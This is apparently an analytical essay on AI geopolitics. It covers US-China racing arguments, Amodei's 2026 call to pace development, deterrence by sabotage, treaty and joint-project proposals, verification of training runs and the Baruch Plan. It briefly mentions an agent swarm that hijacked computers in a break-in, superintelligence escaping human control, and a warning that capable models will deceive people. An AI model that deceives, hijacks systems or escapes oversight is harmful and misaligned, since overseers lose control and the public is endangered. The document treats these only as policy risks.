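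States that disagree about the danger can still strike a bargain. The doubtful state, which puts C at 1, gains only about 0.07 by breaking a joint pause, so a concession worth slightly more than 7% of a safe win could persuade it to keep to one. The worried state, which puts C at 5, values a joint pause at 0.5 and a race at about −0.33, so it could make a generous concession and still prefer the pause to a race. Making defeat less frightening would also work. If the winner's advantage fell from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for a joint pause would fall to 0.81, and even the doubtful state would be willing to stop. However, a government that expects a reward for stopping has a reason to pretend it isn't worried.

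## The argument that one country should get there first

Some people who think superintelligence could endanger everyone still want their own country to build it first. The best-known versions of this argument are American, with China as the rival.

### The case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and warned that the survival of the free world was at stake. He thought the military advantage might be comparable only to that of nuclear weapons.

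Two similar proposals followed that autumn, and Katzke and Futerman quote both. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a comparison to the US project that built the first atomic bombs.

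The strongest version of the argument is that a superintelligence could speed up every kind of military research and so give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. A dictatorship with that advantage could make its rule worldwide and permanent. Its subjects could not hope to escape abroad or be freed by a foreign army, as people under earlier tyrannies could.

A democracy could not prevent this by stopping alone, because its rivals would carry on. Even if they promised to stop too, the temptation to cheat would be enormous. Somebody will therefore build superintelligence, and everyone is safer if the builder is well ahead. A developer with a year's lead can stop to investigate a warning sign, which two developers in a close race dare not do. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could "cash in" part of it for extra work on alignment.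 It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

This last step makes the shared danger a reason to want a national lead. If losing control would kill everyone, even a Kenyan farmer who doesn't care about American power might prefer a comfortable American lead to a close race.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the argument but acknowledges two further points in its favour. If AI stays under control, people would benefit from its cures and inventions sooner. Alignment researchers may also need very capable systems to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI down could slow safety research.

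### How Amodei's position has changed

Amodei now wants AI to advance more slowly. As recently as May 2026, Anthropic insisted in a policy paper that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

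Amodei's plan ends with democratic governments trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which the 2024 proposal had mainly aimed to outmatch. But he still wants democracies to lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants the United States to keep its export controls. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a global, verifiable pause that included China.

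Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September plan. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing down, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. In June, the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argued that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, coordination among democracies can't be enough. President Trump has not moved in the same direction. Rendall and colleagues quote him in September 2026 as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

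### Whether a lead would be decisive

How much power a lead gives depends on its size. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI improving through a long series of levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also note that military strength depends on having many weapons, and that slow progress in robotics could limit how quickly AI could manufacture them.

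Rivals can also catch up by stealing. On a common five-level scale of computer security, only the top level would stop a determined operation by a powerful state, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three in 2025. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft could be disastrous. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he thought American safety work would be mostly irrelevant if other countries stole an AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

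In written answers to the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic estimated that R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6.

China has stayed close despite having far fewer advanced chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says China has kept up partly through smuggled chips and Chinese companies' use of American computing power in foreign data centres. Supporters of a lead can conclude that stricter controls would widen it, but even with a huge advantage in hardware, the United States' lead has so far stayed small enough that one new model could reduce it to six months.

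The best reason to expect a more decisive advantage is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself and a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that this is also when the leading country would be most likely to lose control of its AI, and it would then have no advantage over anyone.

### The Manhattan trap

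Katzke and Futerman broaden this answer into an argument they call the Manhattan trap. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would let its owner defeat every other military power, and then ask what else would be true.

Such a system would have to be stronger than any plausible alliance of armies and other AI systems. It would probably have to become that strong very quickly, because rivals would keep pace with gradual progress or intervene to stop it. But rapid progress leaves little time to work out how to control the system, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail. If they did, the country that built the system would itself face a system stronger than any army.

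The same assumption gives rivals a reason to attack before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman consider how the United States might avoid this, and find that each way out removes a reason for racing or is unlikely to work:

| Why China might not attack | Katzke and Futerman's reply |
|---|---|
| It doesn't realise what superintelligence could do | Then it isn't racing, so the United States doesn't need to race either |
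| It doesn't know how close the Americans are | A project that large would be very hard to hide |
| It expects to win the race itself | Then the race is close, and the United States has no spare time for safety |

Their reply in the first row overlooks a reason to hurry even when nobody else is racing. A government that hasn't noticed the importance of superintelligence this year may notice it next year, and an American president might want to finish before it does.

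The argument is also much weaker against people who want to stay somewhat ahead without dominating anyone. Katzke and Futerman recognise this and distinguish a general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence.

### Using a lead to buy time for safety

A country can't use the same months of its lead for both safety and dominance. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China, needs 9 months of extra alignment work to make its superintelligence safe, and would have to be 6 months ahead to dominate China. If China keeps working at the same speed, the United States will be only 3 months ahead when it finishes the safety work, which is too little to dominate. If both countries stopped for the safety work, the gap between them would stay the same.

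Gaining the lead also uses up time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaces it. Safety tests are also much less useful in a race, because a developer who finds that a system is dangerous may feel unable to stop. Laws and treaties take time too, and better AI does little to make legislatures work faster.

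Rendall and colleagues question whether the United States would use its lead to improve safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that the US government would consider a safety regime important, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They also point out that his plan requires China either to accept American terms or to lose a confrontation without doing more harm than the United States could bear.

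Amodei defends the idea better in his recent essays, because he specifies how the time would be used. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, since models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He expects coordinated pacing to preserve the American lead.

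A 2026 blog post, *America First*, asks whether the United States could slow down without China's agreement. Some people who say that Chinese competition makes this impossible also argue that China is far behind. According to Betz, Amodei warns against the United States delaying if China does not. That warning makes sense if the lead is small, but a lead that a delay would erase also leaves little time for safety work.

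### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, examined the claim that China is racing the United States to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite his 2025 finding that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence about its investments supported this claim. In a later version of the work, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

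Some of those people stood to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The next day he placed a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

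American policy has not looked much like an all-out race either. Rendall and colleagues mention Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the US loosened export controls, contrary to the security response Aschenbrenner had expected, and judges Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers published many of their best models.

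Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025, headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier, and the smuggling that Anthropic describes suggests strong demand for the chips. Public statements and visible investments can't rule out a secret programme, at least a small one.

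Most of this evidence fits a country whose companies want to catch up and sell their products. It doesn't show that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first and dominate the world. That difference matters a great deal to someone who fears conquest, but it is less reassuring to someone who fears loss of control, because a company seeking customers could lose control of a superintelligence just as an army could.

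Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that American belief in a race could start one. If the United States launched a Manhattan Project for AI, China might decide that it needed one too. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they don't think any country is certain to.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states rely on threats instead of trust or speed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang paid for the newspaper advertisement less than two months earlier. They think an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would probably lead to extreme escalation.

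Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence project puts your country's survival at risk whether the rival loses control of the system or keeps control, since a rival in control might use it against you. You therefore have a reason to disable the project whichever outcome you think more likely, and your rival has the same reason to disable yours. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other.

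*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage might escalate. A state could begin by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's models, and end by destroying data centres or chip factories. Ideally, the threat alone would lead each country to avoid provocative projects. This is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it.

Precedents include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. But neither Iran nor Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do.

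Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the proposal deserves further study but have several doubts about it. Sabotage can destroy a data centre, but researchers would still know any better algorithms they had found. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will be able to use less conspicuous facilities, so deterrence would probably slow AI development for a while but not stop it.

Better security could also make deterrence more dangerous. If AI made data centres very hard to hack, missile strikes might be the only way left to threaten them. A government might then fire at a building because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence there. Deterrence also works only on governments that believe the threat. A government that considered superintelligence a fantasy might not expect anybody to attack over it, and could continue developing its AI until somebody attacked.

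Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that countries might train AI systems to watch, outwit and restrain foreign rivals, which could encourage the power-seeking that makes a system dangerous. But countries might train such systems anyway, and a standoff could allow more time for alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

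Deterrence also requires much of the monitoring that a treaty would. If two countries can see each other's projects well enough to decide when to attack, they may also be able to check whether both are keeping an agreement. The agreement would be less likely to start a war, though it might still need threats to enforce it.

### Fearing a shared disaster and still wanting to lead

Someone can, without contradiction, believe that superintelligence endangers everyone and hope that their own country leads. Amodei appears to hold both views. They conflict only when staying ahead makes disaster more likely, for instance by leaving less time for safety work.

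Some people think the hope makes no sense, because nobody could control what they had built. *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". Yudkowsky and Soares warn that treating it as a prize encourages countries to race for it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that Amodei's coalition is against American national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. If any superintelligence built soon would certainly escape control, it wouldn't matter who built it. But someone who sees a 10% chance of losing control still has reason to care who would be in charge in the other 90% of cases.

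People also differ in how they compare defeat with extinction. When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials who share that view might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

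People with the same values can still disagree because they expect different things to happen. Imagine an American who values a world led by the United States at 100, a world governed by agreement at 80, Chinese domination at 20 and loss of control at 0. Suppose there is a 5% chance of losing control if both countries keep to an agreement, and that if China cheats, it gets superintelligence first, with the same chance of losing control as in a race. The table shows how likely China would have to be to cheat before this person should prefer to race.

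| Chance that a race leads to loss of control | If the US has a 60% chance of winning | If the US has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | Race even if China would never cheat |
| 20% | 36% | 4% |
| 40% | 55% | 33% |

The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how much racing adds to the danger, how likely the United States is to win, and whether China could cheat on an agreement without anyone noticing in time. Someone who is confident of an American victory and thinks racing adds no danger should want to race, but someone who expects a close and dangerous race should accept an agreement even if there is a good chance that China will break it.

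Fear of Chinese domination makes little difference. If this person considered Chinese domination as bad as losing control, and so valued it at 0, the 36% in the table would rise only to 37%, because a race can also end in a Chinese victory. Reluctance to share power matters much more. If the person valued a world governed by agreement at 60 instead of 80, the 36% would fall to 6%.

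## Proposals for governing frontier AI jointly

Whether an agreement is better than a race also depends on what the agreement would require. Researchers have drafted several such agreements. One would stop everybody from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while another would have a group of governments build it together.

### A broad treaty first

Governments often deal with a new global problem by signing a framework convention, a treaty that states shared aims and sets up regular meetings. They leave most of the firm commitments to later agreements called protocols. The 1992 United Nations convention on climate change, for example, set no binding limits on emissions, but the Kyoto Protocol added some in 1997.

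In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a framework convention for AI whose first protocol would address global threats to public safety. Its rules would get stricter as the danger increased. Each country could regulate harmless systems as it liked, but developers of riskier systems would need a licence that met common standards. Only an international laboratory could build still more dangerous systems, and nobody could build the most dangerous ones until there were adequate ways to control them. A council would set the limits with advice from a scientific commission, and an agency would check that countries kept to them. A small group of countries could start, but the rules should eventually apply to all.

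Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that the chance of severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core typically has to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. An AI system with a 1% annual chance of causing a global catastrophe would exceed a similar limit a hundredfold. But nobody can yet measure an AI system's risk that precisely, so Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest relying on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. Experts' estimates vary so widely that this could put many systems under the strictest rules.

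A framework convention suits people who are unsure how dangerous AI will be, since the same treaty could lead to almost no restrictions or to very severe ones. The drawback is that a country can sign the convention and then refuse the protocols. For example, the United States joined the climate convention but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol.

### An agency for inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't secretly use civilian nuclear material to make weapons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each of its methods for lessons that an AI inspectorate could use. Such an inspectorate could inspect data centres, set safety standards and approve national regulators.

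An agency would not need to take a position on whether anyone should build superintelligence, because its members would decide whether it enforced a complete ban or only made sure that companies protected their models from theft. This design therefore depends on weaker assumptions than the others: that one country's AI can harm people in another, and that inspectors can tell whether a country is following the rules.

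The IAEA's inspections also help countries trade. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that countries became more willing to share civilian nuclear technology once they had some assurance that buyers would not use it for weapons. An AI agency might similarly make it safer to sell chips abroad.

But detecting a violation doesn't stop it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that the IAEA mainly refers apparent violations to governments, usually through the UN Security Council. The United States and China, the two leading AI countries, can each veto the Council's decisions. If an AI agency with the same arrangement caught either one breaking the rules, that country could block the Council from acting.

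### A halt to superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was a scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supported building it. More than 70,000 people have signed the statement, and the institute lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and eight Nobel laureates among them.

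This statement calls for a specific policy, unlike the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. But it doesn't specify who would decide when the conditions have been met. People could reasonably disagree about whether agreement among 80% of scientists would count as a consensus, or whether the public support has to come from the country building the system or from the whole world.

Others have proposed enacting a ban by treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a limit on the computing power that anyone could use to develop an AI system. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides the text of a treaty with a commentary.

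Their limits depend on how many basic calculations, or operations, a developer uses to train a model. Nobody could use more than 10^24, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller projects would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

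The United States and China would initially make up the treaty's executive council, and each would have a veto. Other countries could join, but those that refused would get no AI chips. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and don't think AI developers are on track to solve alignment in time. They admit that their plan would give up the American lead and many of AI's benefits, and that governments don't yet have the political will for it. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeated that last point when they published a version of the draft in July.

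They also want to stop before AI can do much of the work of AI research. After that point, AI might find more efficient training methods that get around the limits, and governments would have to control how people used existing models, which is much more intrusive. Dario Amodei reported in September 2026 that AI was already helping to build its successors, so a halt starting now would probably need some of those stricter controls.

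### Building it together

The philosopher William MacAskill sketches a joint project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It would resemble Intelsat, an international organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could invest and join. Members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

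The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Founders could also shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, so that no government could take the model for itself.

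MacAskill hopes that a project without close rivals could slow down at the most dangerous moments. To get far enough ahead, it would train models with perhaps three or ten times as much computing power as anyone would otherwise use. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. For Scher and colleagues, that would defeat the purpose. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, nine governments could lose control of one just as easily as a company could. If China stayed out, the project might still be in a race.

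### A convention when progress speeds up

Another of William MacAskill's proposals, which Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* dates to the same day in January 2026, is a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for a month once a panel of experts decided that AI progress had begun to accelerate dramatically. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to the convention, where they would draft treaties on AI and on the problems it might soon create, such as new weapons, claims to resources in space and the rights of conscious machines.

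MacAskill thinks countries will take the danger more seriously when it is obviously close, and that better AI could help them negotiate. A country with a lead of several months should also be able to accept a month's pause. But if AI improved so fast that everything important happened within weeks, the delegates might arrive too late. The panel could also raise a false alarm or argue about the evidence for too long.

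### Why a shared danger does not settle the choice

Here is how the five designs compare:

| Design | Who would belong | What it would restrict | Who would decide | How anyone would check | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | A core group, then every country | AI above agreed levels of risk | A council with scientific advisers | An agency and a licensing system | Experts can rank AI systems by risk |
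| Inspection agency | Ideally every country with large data centres | Whatever its members agree on | Member governments | Inspections | AI can harm other countries, and inspectors can detect violations |
| Moratorium | The US and China, then everyone | Large training runs and some research | The US and China, each with a veto | Chip tracking, inspectors and spies | Superintelligence may escape control, and nobody can soon make it safe |
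| Joint project | Nine founders, then other investors | Frontier training outside the project | Mostly the US, with limits on major decisions | Shared control of data centres and models | More time and care could make superintelligence safe |
| Global convention | The US and countries that pause with it | Frontier development for a month, then whatever the treaties cover | Mostly the US | Countries would have to show that they had paused | People will recognise the acceleration in time |

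Someone who believes that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone could support any of these proposals. The choice depends on other factors, such as how hard alignment is, whether governments can detect cheating, and how much people trust the United States.

Two people who care only about avoiding disaster, and who agree about the danger, can still disagree about whether to halt development or pursue it jointly. For example, they might both think that a careful joint project would have a 10% chance of losing control, and that a secret project built in defiance of a moratorium would have a 40% chance. The moratorium is then safer if the chance of a secret project succeeding is below 25%. A person who puts that chance at 10% should want a halt, but one who puts it at 50% should want the joint project.

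### How governments could check each other

Training an AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Most proposals for verification therefore start with the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how governments could find chips, check that known chips are not being used for large training runs, and confirm that safety test results are genuine.

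#### Counting chips

Inspectors could compare the number of chips made by factories with the number in declared data centres. They could look for hidden data centres using electricity use, satellite images and whistleblower reports. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations, because a country could commit one without the other.

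The number of missing chips matters more than the percentage. If the world had 10 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 100,000 running at full speed could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours. If inspectors accounted for 99.99%, the missing 1,000 could reach it in 12 days. But Scher and colleagues set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous. A training run a thousand times larger would take those 1,000 chips about 32 years.

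#### Seeing what a data centre is doing

A satellite can show that a building is large and hot, but not whether the chips inside are running weather forecasts or training a superintelligence. Countries would have to let others inspect these buildings, and they may have good reasons to refuse. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn things about his security forces that foreign powers could use against him.

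They describe a way to check a training run without revealing the model. Suppose China wants to show the United States that it has followed the rules:

1. Hardware in the Chinese data centre calculates a short code from the model, the data and the software, like a fingerprint. The code reveals nothing about them, but changing any of them would change the code.
2. China later brings the same material to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard. A computer there recalculates the code to make sure that China hasn't swapped anything.
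3. The computer runs tests on the material. The United States can keep some of the tests secret so that China can't prepare for them.
4. Only the results leave the building.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the fingerprints, and purpose-built devices on a data centre's network might also do so. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that organisations can run agreed code on one another's private data. But it warns that the chips' existing features were not designed to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

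In July 2025, Harack and colleagues concluded that countries could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that a few years of serious work would probably make it possible. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because armies don't want rivals examining their equipment.

A cheater might split one large training run into a thousand small jobs to avoid attention. Harack and colleagues suggest checking small jobs at random. If inspectors checked 1% of them, they would have a 99.996% chance of inspecting at least one of the thousand, although they would still have to recognise it as part of a larger run.

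#### What happens when training gets cheaper

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. They would let people own up to 16 H100s without monitoring. The table shows what would happen if research continued at this rate, again assuming that the chips ran at full speed:

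| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Time needed with 16 chips | Largest unmonitored cluster that would be as safe as 16 chips today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 2 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | Less than 1 chip |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | Less than 1 chip |

After a little over four years, developers could do what now takes 10^24 operations with fewer than 10^22, and the treaty would not even require them to report it. Governments could lower the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Cheaper chips would make this worse. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than most individuals can afford, but many more people could buy them at a tenth of the price.

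This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as computing power. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about as much computing power as two years of ordinary progress. A similar breakthrough made in secret could defeat the limits before anyone noticed.

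### Whether a world body would have too much power

An organisation that could inspect every large data centre and forbid research might become oppressive. Governments could use its records to watch scientists they disliked, or they could call a rival's harmless project dangerous.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some of this risk, but they think the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared control to prevent abuse.

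Their reply works better for a moratorium than for a joint project. Officials enforcing a moratorium could stop other people from building superintelligence but would not have one themselves. A joint project would build one, and that could make a small group unstoppable. MacAskill's kill switches and divided models should make it harder for the United States to seize the project, but they would do little if most of the founders decided to dominate everyone else.

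### Whether the leaders would shut out everyone else

The forum post *The perpetual technological cage* predicts that the first countries to build a superintelligence will stop others from following, as the first nuclear powers did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five countries as nuclear powers and required all its other members to do without nuclear weapons.

Officials from other countries have long objected to that arrangement. In 1998, after India tested nuclear weapons, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, wrote the essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. In 2004, Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian who then led the IAEA, rejected the idea that it was wrong for some countries to seek weapons of mass destruction but acceptable for others to rely on them.

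A moratorium could be fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because nobody would be allowed a superintelligence, including the United States and China, which lead in AI. But those two countries would keep their existing models, most of the world's AI chips and their UN Security Council vetoes, so they would probably still be ahead if the ban ended.

The joint project is much more open to this objection. MacAskill tells Americans that it would let them entrench their dominance in AI. He proposes that the arrangement be temporary and that a permanent one replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the founders might have a superintelligence by then, and countries without one would have little power to demand better terms.

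### Who would speak for humanity

Cass-Beggs and colleagues object that a small, unrepresentative group of people in rich countries is making decisions about AI that affect the whole world. Some of the proposed replacements would not be much more representative. The United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's people, would initially hold all the seats on the moratorium's executive council. The joint project's nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's people.

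MacAskill would reserve 10% of the joint project's shares for countries that agreed to stop training frontier models, half divided equally and half by population. Kenya would get less than 0.1% of all shares and India about 1%. A country would need to provide more than 1% of the investment to get a seat on the board. Together, the founders would have 67% of the votes, just enough to make any major decision without outside support. MacAskill calls his choice of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

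The best argument for a small group of countries is speed, since two governments can agree faster than 190. An agreement that left out the leading AI countries would also achieve little. Giving every country one vote would not be obviously fair, because Tuvalu would have as much say as India.

Some Chinese scientists have also warned about the danger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and Andrew Yao, who warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Neither remark is an endorsement of any of these designs. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, China wants to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI. The world could then end up with two sets of institutions,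 each claiming to act for humanity.

Countries without a dangerous technology can sometimes set the rules for it. The Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles led the negotiations for the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. No country in the region had any, but all five recognised nuclear powers later promised not to use theirs against the treaty's members. African or Latin American governments could similarly agree to refuse any data centre that outsiders could not inspect, and developers looking for land and electricity would have to take that condition into account.

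A small group of countries may also be better suited to stopping AI projects than to permitting them. Under the moratorium draft, either American or Chinese inspectors can refuse to approve a training run, which makes it easy to stop a dangerous one. But the two governments could lift the ban together without asking anyone else. If the danger falls on everyone, there is a good case for letting a few countries stop a project quickly but requiring much wider agreement before anyone builds a superintelligence.

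## How far governments and companies have acted on the claim

All of these proposals ask governments to give up something they value because of a danger to everyone. Scholars of international relations have studied how often that happens. In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues described a process they called securitisation. Somebody presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience accepts this, and the government takes measures that people would normally refuse, such as conscription. Macrosecuritisation is the same process on a larger scale, in which states are persuaded to treat something as a threat to all of humanity that calls for exceptional measures.

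Governments may ignore a warning, or repeat it in speeches and carry on as before. The political scientists Nathan Sears and Matthew Rendall found that great powers have often failed to act on threats to humanity. Sears blamed this largely on rivalry. Leaders who hear that a weapon endangers the whole world also hear that an enemy may get it first, and they tend to act on the second warning.

### The Baruch Plan

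In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch told a United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors could enter any country, and no government could veto its own punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

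Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out the controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto.

Both governments said that nuclear weapons endangered the world, but they disagreed about who should be vulnerable while the system was being set up. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

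Neither side did much to earn the other's trust. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks, and President Truman warned Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until other countries could not arm. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

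If both governments would really have preferred a world without the bomb, they were in a trust dilemma, and better inspections might have made an agreement possible. But no wording would have helped if Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did. Historians still disagree about this, so the case shows that shared fear was not enough for an agreement, but not exactly what was missing.

Later arms control is partial evidence against this pessimism. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed, with Britain, to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. Treaties in 1987 and 1991 eliminated whole classes of missile and many long-range warheads. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000.

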